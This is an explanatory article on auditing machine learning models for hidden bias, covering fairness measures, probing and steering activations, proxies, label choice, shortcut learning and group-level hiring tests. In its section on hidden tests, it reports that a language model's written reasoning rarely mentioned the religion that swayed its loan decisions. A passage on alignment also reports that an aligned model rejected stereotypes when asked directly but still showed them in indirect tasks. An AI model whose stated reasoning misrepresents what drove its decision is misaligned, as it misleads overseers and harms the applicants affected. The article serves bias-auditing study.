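# Detecting hidden bias in machine learning models beyond distribution-shift testing

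## What hidden bias is and what an audit has to establish

A machine learning model has hidden bias when its decisions depend on a protected attribute, or on a stand-in for it, and the tests applied so far do not show this. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that should not affect the model's decision, whether the model is sorting job applications for an employer, scoring borrowers for a lender or reading scans for a hospital. An audit systematically examines a model against stated requirements. An audit for hidden bias looks for dependences that can be missed by ordinary accuracy figures and even by out-of-distribution tests, which use data from another hospital or a later year.

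### How a model picks up race or gender

A model learns its rules from examples with known answers, such as X-rays marked "fluid" or "no fluid". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program runs the examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the known answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. After many rounds, the weights encode whatever associations between input and answer helped reduce the error, even if some are only coincidences in the training examples.

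A standard example is a model trained to sort pictures into landbirds and waterbirds, where most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that such a model often learns the background, scores well in training, and then fails on a landbird in front of a lake. The correlation between background and bird type is spurious. A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the model should rely on the water rather than on the bird's own features.

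In decisions about people, models often rely on a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Deleting the race column from a dataset therefore achieves less than people hope. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, calls the belief that deleting the column is enough a folk theory, and gives the ZIP code as an input that can bring race back in. First names can do the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a bank's records happen to contain several borrowers called Jamila who defaulted, and the model learns to mark down the name. The pattern may be a coincidence in a few records, or the name may be a proxy for race. Some proxies are hard for people to detect. *Reading Race* (2021) found that models could predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans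 in which clinicians cannot easily see it.

### Three measures of fairness

The most direct way to look for bias is to compare a model's decisions across groups. Suppose an employer's model invites some applicants to interview and, optimistically, that the employer later learns which applicants could have done the job. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
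| Able, invited | 40 | 24 |
| Able, turned down | 10 | 6 |
| Unable, invited | 10 | 6 |
| Unable, turned down | 40 | 64 |

Write G for the group, Y = 1 for an applicant who is able, and Ŷ = 1 for an invitation.

**Equal selection rates** require P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The model invites 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, so it fails this criterion.

**Equal error rates**, also called equalized odds, require the false negative rate and the false positive rate to be the same in both groups. The false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G), is the share of able people whom the model rejects. It is 20% in both groups (10/50 in A and 6/30 in B). The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G), is the share of unable people whom the model invites. It is 20% in group A (10/50) but about 9% in group B (6/70), so the model fails this criterion too.

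**Calibration by group** applies to models that output a score S between 0 and 1. It requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) = s, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that Y = 1 in every group. A model that outputs only yes or no has no score to check, so auditors instead compare the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G), which here is the share of invited people who are able. The model passes on this measure because the value is again 80% in both groups (40/50 and 24/30).

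This conflict arises for any model that makes mistakes when the share of able people differs between groups, as it does here (50% against 30%). Such a model cannot equalise the positive predictive value and both error rates. The best-known dispute over this concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and both sides' claims were true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones, while the tool's defenders said that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

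An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and justify the choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice on the consequences of the decision. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look. Equal false positive rates may matter most for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A doctor who reads a clinical score against a single threshold needs the score to be calibrated.

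All of these measures compare outcomes, so they can't identify what the model relied on. The table is equally consistent with a model that responds only to skill and one that infers an applicant's group from their name and marks them down for it. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to change the input or something inside the model and see whether the decision changes.

### Activations, probes and interventions

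Most image classifiers and all current language models are neural networks, which process an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined chest X-ray networks whose next-to-last layer holds 1,024 numbers per image. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of disease. The 1,024 numbers are unlabeled, so nobody can look up whether one of them stands for race.

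Auditors usually use a probe to find out whether a model's activations encode an attribute. They run many inputs whose attribute is known through the model without changing its weights, save the activations, and train a small classifier to predict the attribute from them. If the classifier does well on inputs it has not seen, the activations contain information about the attribute. Researchers usually report its performance as AUC (or AUROC), the chance that it gives a random input with the attribute a higher score than a random input without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

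An intervention alters the activations while the model is running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a common method that averages the activations for each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a concept direction v, for instance from "male" to "female". Steering then replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and the remaining layers run as usual. Ablation removes the direction instead. If the decision changes, that is evidence that the model's output depends on what the direction represents, which may include more than the intended concept.

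Both techniques need white-box access, meaning that the auditor can inspect and change the model's internals. With black-box access the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. The typical black-box test uses a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the attribute under test, such as the same résumé under two names. The model's owner only has to let the auditor submit queries. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) argues that this test is weak because a concept like gender is not confined to a few words that can be swapped. A model may ignore "he" and "she" and still respond to other words that imply gender.

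### Encoding, use and harm

Discussions of bias often conflate three questions. The first is whether the model encodes the attribute, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. The second is whether the model uses the attribute, meaning that changing it in the activations changes the decision. The third is whether that use harms anyone.

In an invented résumé screener, the next-to-last layer holds two numbers: e, the applicant's years of experience, and n, which is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The score is 0.1 × e + 0 × n, and everyone with 0.5 or more gets an interview. A probe would predict gender from n without error, yet flipping n changes no decision, so the screener encodes gender but does not use it. If the weight on n is −0.1 instead of 0, a woman needs six years of experience while a man still needs five, but the probe's result doesn't change.

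Real networks behave like the harmless version more often than one might expect. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. A probe for tense still reached about 83% accuracy on one of these models, compared with 50% for guessing, and did practically as well on a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with. When the researchers used random embeddings instead, probe accuracy fell to 60–63%.

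The published version of the chest X-ray study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, includes an even starker control. A probe predicted patients' race with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 from a network trained only on everyday photographs, about as well as from the networks trained to detect disease. Even a network with random weights, which cannot have learned to rely on race, gave 0.67 to 0.75. The scans contain information about race, and almost any processing preserves some of it. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race. It is necessary in their set-up, where the probe has the same simple form as the model's last layer and takes the same inputs. This does not hold for probes in general, and Barez and colleagues warn against inferring from a probe's low accuracy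 that a property is absent.

Showing that a model uses an attribute does not show that the use is harmful either. For example, suppose a clinic's model decides which patients to invite for cervical screening. Changing the patient's sex in the model's activations changes the decision, so the model uses sex. But this does not harm patients without a cervix, because they don't need the screening.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured all of this on the same models, using 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from it, retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained, and recorded the fall in AUC. Probes predicted sex best (0.942), but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001.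 Removing race (0.83) lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), but removing it lowered the AUC most, by 0.018. The classifier's AUC differed by 0.069 on average between the racial groups it served best and worst, and removing race barely changed that gap. A group gap can therefore exist with almost no measurable use of race. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how common the diseases are and how they look on the scans, with some noise from the smaller groups.

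The word "measurable" matters in that sentence because the subtraction removes only linear traces. A more flexible classifier could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 afterwards. The models were also frozen, whereas hospitals commonly fine-tune theirs. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* draws a tighter connection between encoding and unfairness. It reports results from networks trained for the diagnostic tasks themselves, under a heading which states that encoding "leads to fairness gaps". *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* tests the link in each model by checking whether the size of the fairness gap changes with the strength of encoding. Testing each model seems safer, given how much the results differ.

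### A shift in decisions, or a wrong

The word "bias" has two meanings, and audit reports switch between them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses it descriptively, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute, which an experiment can establish. Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) includes prejudicial, discriminatory and unjust outcomes in the definition. An experiment alone can't settle whether an outcome is unjust, because that is a normative question. Hidden bias here means bias in the descriptive sense, on an attribute that somebody has already judged should not affect the decision.

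That judgement can be hard in medicine. In the X-ray models of Kim and colleagues, age was easy to read and the models used it. Removing it lowered AUC by 0.012, far more than removing race or sex did. Enlarged hearts and fluid in or around the lungs are related to age and visible on the image. Radiologists also take a patient's age into account, so a model that does the same is not obviously at fault. It could still be wrong in a particular case, for example if it missed an enlarged heart because the patient was 25. Cyberey and colleagues had the same problem with sex when they tested language models on medical exam questions, so they discarded the questions where biological sex could change the clinical outcome.

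Auditors should write down the requirement before testing, because a measured dependence on a concept can't show bias until they have specified whether the output should depend on that concept. In Cyberey and colleagues' scheme, an auditor states for each concept whether the output should be invariant to it or depend on it, and sets a threshold below which sensitivity counts as negligible. For instance, a college admissions model should give the same answer whatever gender appears on the application, but a different answer when the applicant lacks the required education.

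### Hidden from which tests?

A bias is hidden only relative to a stated set of tests, and adding one test can reveal it. Cyberey and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1 rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. When they changed the stated gender in the application, the average rating moved by less than 1%. When they left gender out of the text and instead steered the model's internal representation of it, they measured a sensitivity of 5%, with men more likely to get the "bad" rating. The two figures are not quite the same quantity, since the first is a gap between groups of applications and the second is a slope as the gender concept grows stronger. An auditor who ran only the first test would have passed the model on gender.

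An auditor can also test a language model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, but a biased model can pass this test. Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence on religious affiliation to loan applications and found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The written reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. This can happen even if nobody concealed anything. A finding of no hidden bias therefore means little until the auditor lists the attributes and proxies checked, the tests used, and the smallest effect each test could have detected.

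## Where bias comes from and why it stays out of sight

An audit starts with a list of places where bias could be, because most tests can only check an attribute or proxy that someone has named. Four places are worth checking in almost any system: the label that the model learned to predict, inputs that reveal an attribute the model was not given, a training process that favours the features that are easiest to use, and later training that changes a language model's answers without removing the association behind them.

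### A label that stands in for something else

Developers often have no record of what they want to predict, so they train the model on something they do have. For example, a hospital that wants to know who needs care might train its model on cost, because its database has no number for need.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced the consequences of that substitution in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision. The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They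 also knew the algorithm's inputs and label, which outsiders rarely do. The inputs left out race, and the label was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia were also worse. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

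A routine calibration check would have missed all of this, because it would have compared the scores with cost, and the scores were roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The scores were not calibrated for the number of chronic conditions, because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underrate the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the spending gap, including practical obstacles to reaching care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

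Data from other hospitals would not have exposed the problem either, as long as the auditor still treated cost as the correct answer. The manufacturer found the gap in its own national data on 3.7 million patients, but only by repeating the researchers' comparison of scores with illness.

The strongest evidence that the label caused the bias comes from an experiment that changed little except the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way on the same patients, again without race, and examined which patients ranked in the top 3% of risk.

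| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Any of the three labels was defensible, but the choice among them nearly doubled the Black share. When the manufacturer tried a label that combined cost and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. An auditor who can retrain a model can compare labels in the same way. The replacement label needs scrutiny too, since a count of diagnosed conditions will miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

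Labels in other fields have similar defects. Hiring models learn from supervisors' ratings, which may reflect race and gender bias, and policing models learn from recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look.

### Race in inputs that seem free of it

Many radiologists assumed that X-ray images did not show a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from scans, then tried to identify what the networks relied on.

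| Input to the race predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same dataset as in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, a different dataset | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans, a different dataset | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

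In the degraded-image tests, the networks predicted race well even from images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. These images had been through a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and keeps fine texture. The networks also did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, so a developer could not prevent the prediction by covering up one region.

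The comparison with radiologists is weaker than the rest. Gichoya and colleagues report no trial in which radiologists attempted the task, and rely on a general belief that people cannot do it. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* says that radiologists do no better than chance, which fits that belief.

Later work has revised the 2022 account of how networks identify race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks were not relying on body build, disease or differences in how hospitals took the images, although AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, which suggests that disease played some part. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a method for describing the differences between two sets of scans in words, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. In *The Impact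 of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite evidence that view position, the direction from which the X-ray was taken, contributes a good deal, and that a simple count of grey levels is enough to identify race. An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the image carries information about race on either account, but if view position does contribute, it belongs on the list of proxies.

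The other revision concerns models that nobody trained to predict race. The high figures come from networks trained only for that task. Sutariya and Petersen instead trained a network to diagnose disease, taking precautions from earlier research such as using only frontal images and one image per patient. A probe for race on its activations reached an AUC of only 0.64 on patients from the same hospital and 0.62 on patients from another. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC at the other hospital to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. Their test set had just 1,430 images, and they did not train a network without the precautions for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the precautions helped. It does show that race need not be easy to predict from a diagnostic model's activations, though *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*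 links stronger encoding to larger fairness gaps.

Racial differences in X-ray models may also arise when a threshold is used to turn a model's scores into decisions. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray models by adding simple classifiers to nine public networks, then compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model showed a significant difference in AUC, so each ranked the scans of sick and healthy patients about equally well in every group. But hospitals use a threshold to decide which scans to flag, and applying the same threshold to everyone gave different false positive rates across groups. The difference was significant in 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy scans, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6.

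The same pattern appeared when Lotfinia and colleagues used a network with random weights, so it is unlikely to come from anything the networks had learned. The models may still have used race, however, because even random weights preserve some information about race, which the classifier on top could use.

### Why deleting the race column fails

The simplest remedy for racial bias is to withhold race from the model. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm whose developers had done exactly that, and a little probability theory explains why it didn't help. Let Y be the label, A the protected attribute and X the remaining inputs. A model that predicts Y as well as possible from X alone will output

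E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(A = a | X) × E[Y | X, A = a]

The right-hand side averages the predictions the model would make for each group, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to that group given everything else in the record. The better the remaining inputs predict race, the closer this average comes to the prediction of a model that has the race column.

Suppose that equally ill patients cost $9,000 a year in group A and $7,200 in group B, and that the model is given each patient's illness and ZIP code but not the group. In a ZIP code where 90% of patients belong to group B, it predicts 0.9 × 7,200 + 0.1 × 9,000 = $7,380. Where 10% belong to group B, it predicts $8,820. The two predictions differ by $1,440, so this single crude proxy preserves much of the $1,800 difference between the groups.

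Real records contain many proxies. The inputs to the health-care algorithm included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs from the previous year. The earlier costs are probably the most damaging, because if the system has spent little on a patient so far, the algorithm will probably predict low costs for next year too. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone (routine bedside measurements such as heart rate).

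A developer could go further and try to remove every trace of race from the inputs. Gichoya and colleagues think this may be impossible for medical images, because models could still detect race after the images had been degraded in many different ways. They recommend building models to equalise outcomes, auditing them by race, and including self-reported race in datasets where possible. An organisation that deletes race from its records can no longer make the comparison that exposed the bias in the health-care algorithm.

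### Why training favours the easy feature

The presence of a proxy doesn't explain why a model would rely on it when better evidence is available. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies this question using tasks in which the proper feature always gives the right answer. Its running example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. The animal's shape is enough to tell them apart, but most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand.

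They analysed linear classifiers, which compute

h = w_shape × shape + w_back × background

Here background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and a positive h means "cow". Given enough time, the usual training method approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that score every training cow at least 1 and every training camel at most −1.

If all cows have a shape value of exactly 1 and all camels −1, this classifier ignores the background, even if 99% of the cows stand on grass. A cow on grass requires w_shape + w_back ≥ 1, a cow on sand requires w_shape − w_back ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 for shape and 0 for background. So correlation alone does not make the finished classifier use the background.

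Real pictures vary in difficulty, though. Suppose the many cows on grass include one seen from behind, with a shape value of only 0.2, while the few cows on sand are all clear, with a value of 1. The camels follow the same pattern, with sand and grass swapped. A classifier that ignores the background needs a shape weight of 5 to give the cow seen from behind a score of 1. But weights of 1.67 for shape and 0.67 for background also meet every requirement, and their combined size (the square root of the sum of squares) is 1.8 instead of 5. Training favours smaller weights, so it produces this second solution. If the classifier later meets a cow seen from behind on sand, the score is 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the cow is classified as a camel.

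Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They observed on real image data that the weights needed to fit a set of examples grow with the size of the set, and they suspect that larger sets simply contain more hard cases. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed to fit only the exceptions (cows on sand, camels on grass) divided by the size needed to fit all the examples. For tasks of this kind they proved that

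1 − 2√r ≤ w_back ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare and r is 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8. As r approaches 1, the upper limit forces the background weight towards zero.

A statistical skew can arise even when no example is harder than another. Training starts with weights near zero, where every example has about the same influence, and adjusts them in many small steps. If a share p of the animals stand on their usual background, the first step raises the background weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the shape weight in proportion to 1. With p = 0.95, the background weight rises 90% as much as the shape weight. Later steps should undo this, but they shrink as the model fits its examples better, and recovery is slower when the original correlation is stronger. The background's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training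 time, so the influence that remains after 1,000 steps is not halved until step 1,000,000.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers built an image set in which a spurious feature matched the label exactly half the time. They then copied the matching images until those images outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new hard cases, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature.

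In a résumé screener's training data, the counterpart of the cows on sand might be the few women among an employer's past engineering hires. The two skews suggest checking how many such exceptions the data contains and whether they include difficult cases, such as a strong candidate with an unusual career. Duplicating the women's records would even out the numbers but add no difficult cases. A model can also do worse on a rare group when membership in the group has no correlation with the label. In another experiment, most pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, in the same proportions for both animals. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test pictures had the green tint.

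The proofs cover linear classifiers on unusually clean tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect messier problems to add further causes of failure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes one such cause, which matters in medicine. Models tend to adopt a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Chest X-rays fit that description, since the networks that Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained in *Drop the shortcuts* predicted race with an average AUC of 0.948 but radiological findings with only 0.744.

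Wang and colleagues tried to make the easy feature harder by rotating, shearing, shrinking and warping the training images. Race prediction dropped to 0.776, while the detection of findings fell less, to 0.724. The average gap in error rates between racial groups went from 0.055 to 0.052, a change far smaller than the uncertainty around either figure. Either the race signal contributed little to the gap, or what remained of the signal was enough to produce it.

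### Training that changes the answer and leaves the association

Developers further train language models to give helpful and acceptable answers, a stage often called alignment. Alignment can teach a model to reject a stereotype when asked about it directly. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stereotype also disappears from less direct tasks by comparing Llama 3 70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, before and after alignment.

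The study used 9,232 prompts in two matched forms. An explicit prompt asked how much the model agreed with a statement, for example one that linked "black" to a grenade and "white" to a walkman. An implicit prompt gave the model the words "walkman" and "grenade" and told it to write "black" or "white" after each, using each colour word once. Other prompts replaced the objects with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives or with words for guilt and innocence. An unbiased model should agree with close to 0% of the explicit stereotypes and, on the implicit task, pair "black" with the negative word about 50% of the time.

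| Share of biased answers | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An auditor who asked only direct questions would have concluded that alignment had nearly solved the problem. Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours, and so was not applying whatever it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the implicit bias figure dropped to 38.5%. When they told the model to treat the words purely as colours, it stayed at 93.6%.

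They looked for the same explanation in the activations by means of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The second run used a question asking whether a placeholder word referred to race or to color. The researchers replaced the placeholder's activations with those of "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Averaged over layers, their "race blind score" is

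r_blind = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

A positive score means the activations push the answer towards colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the implicit prompts, almost the same as on prompts that specified colours (0.189). It scored −0.345 on prompts with names. Before alignment, the model scored −0.022, close to neutral.

If the model makes biased pairings because it fails to represent race, making it represent race should reduce them. Sun and colleagues inserted activations taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts, and biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Lightly retraining the early layers on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms lowered the figure to 42.3%. The retraining also lowered explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%.

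That 61.1% points to a gap in the argument. The researchers ran the patching and the interventions on the smaller Llama 3 8B, and the aligned 8B model failed the explicit test that the 70B model passed. For the 70B model they had only descriptive evidence, from a method that turns activations into readable text. On implicit prompts, the aligned version gave 74.4% fewer race-related readings of "black" and "white" than the version before alignment. This fits their explanation, but they did not test whether inserting race into the 70B model's activations would reduce the biased pairings. It is also unclear how much the word-pairing task shows about how a model treats people. Many English phrases that have nothing to do with race link "black" with bad things, and the model's preference disappeared when the prompts used names. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could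 plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for offensive output but a poor guide to hiring or lending decisions.

The percentages come from a 2024 model family, but bias can stay hidden in newer models too, as it did in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Hofmann and colleagues found that models made covertly racist decisions when dialect was the only cue.

### A list of suspects

Before testing, an auditor can write down these possibilities. Each entry should name the attribute, how it could affect the decision and the group it would disadvantage, so that a later test can prove the entry wrong.

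1. Write down what the decision should respond to and, separately, what the label records. Note anything that could drive the two apart for one group, and find a second measure of the real target to compare with the scores.
2. Train a separate model to predict the protected attribute from exactly the inputs that the audited model receives. Record its AUC and the inputs that contribute most. Include traces of past treatment, such as earlier spending, and technical details, such as the view position of an X-ray.
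3. Cross-tabulate the attribute with the label and count the distinct examples in the smallest cell. Read some of them to see whether they include hard cases.
4. For each suspicious correlation, decide whether it exists in the world or comes from the way somebody collected the data. One hospital's habits will probably not recur in another hospital's data, so a test there may expose a model that relies on them. A correlation that holds everywhere will survive the move and help the model pass.
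5. For a language model, list the indirect cues that a direct question would miss, including names, dialect and words with a second meaning. Obtain the version from before alignment if the developer will provide it.
6. Record the decision threshold, who chose it and which people's data they used.
7. List the protected attributes for which no records exist. The audit cannot compare outcomes across those groups until someone collects or estimates the missing information.

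## Comparing outcomes by group and changing one attribute at a time

An auditor who already suspects certain attributes of causing bias usually tests the model's behaviour first, because this needs only black-box access. The two standard tests are comparing outcomes by group and submitting counterfactual pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one attribute. Pairs can identify the cause of a gap, which a group comparison can't, but only if the auditor can change the attribute in the input.

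### The four-fifths rule

The selection-rate ratio, or impact ratio, divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group:

r = s_group / s_highest

Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a selection procedure puts a racial, ethnic or sex group at a disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is a valid guide to job performance.

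A gap smaller than the threshold can still count if it is large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

The rule may soon lose its official standing, though auditors could still calculate the ratio. OPM (2026), the US government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its own regulations after the Justice Department called them unlawful in an opinion of June 9, 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw them altogether has gone to the White House for review.

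The result depends heavily on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose a model screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the ratio pooled across both jobs is exactly 1. The model's higher selection rate for group B in job 2 does not help a group B applicant who wanted job 1.

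The auditor also has to rule out chance. The usual test divides the gap between the two rates by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here n is the number of applicants in each group and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. In job 1, p is 0.4 and z is 0.2/0.069 = 2.9. If the model treated both groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

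If each group has 10 applicants and the model selects 5 from one and 3 from the other, the ratio is still 0.6 but z is only 0.9. At these selection rates, the test can't detect the gap until each group has about 47 people. If the rates are 50% and 40%, which exactly meets the four-fifths threshold, each group needs about 190. Many employers never receive that many applications from a minority group for one job, so "no significant difference" may only mean that the auditor had too little data.

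### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other companies. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The applicants had played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role from random records in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a recommendation, and employers are likely to reject the others without reading their applications. The classifier does not receive an applicant's name, race or gender.

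Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and included only those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows and keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions below 5%.

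| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled (White: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled rate ÷ White rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 47 of 883 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
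| Extra recommendations if the most-selected group's rate had applied there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 25.87% figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, and many of those applications succeeded. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 25.87% as the share of applicants, but that share should be 30.70%. The 11,513 missing recommendations, equal to about 7% of all applications from Black applicants, are a better measure of the damage.

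Earlier audits found little bias because they pooled applications. The vendor's researchers had combined all applications across positions and employers, and Bommasani and colleagues also found little bias when they did the same. Even pooling by occupation hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, which just passes, but 16.7% of the individual positions failed. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that earlier research also covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas.

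Bana and Stanford HAI both attribute the masking to cancellation, as in the two-job example. They describe a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The published counts suggest that dilution mattered more, because only 4 positions failed in the opposite direction, with adverse impact against White applicants. Most of the pool probably came from positions with fairly close rates, which pulled the average towards 1. Smaller advantages for Black applicants in some positions may also have offset part of the gap.

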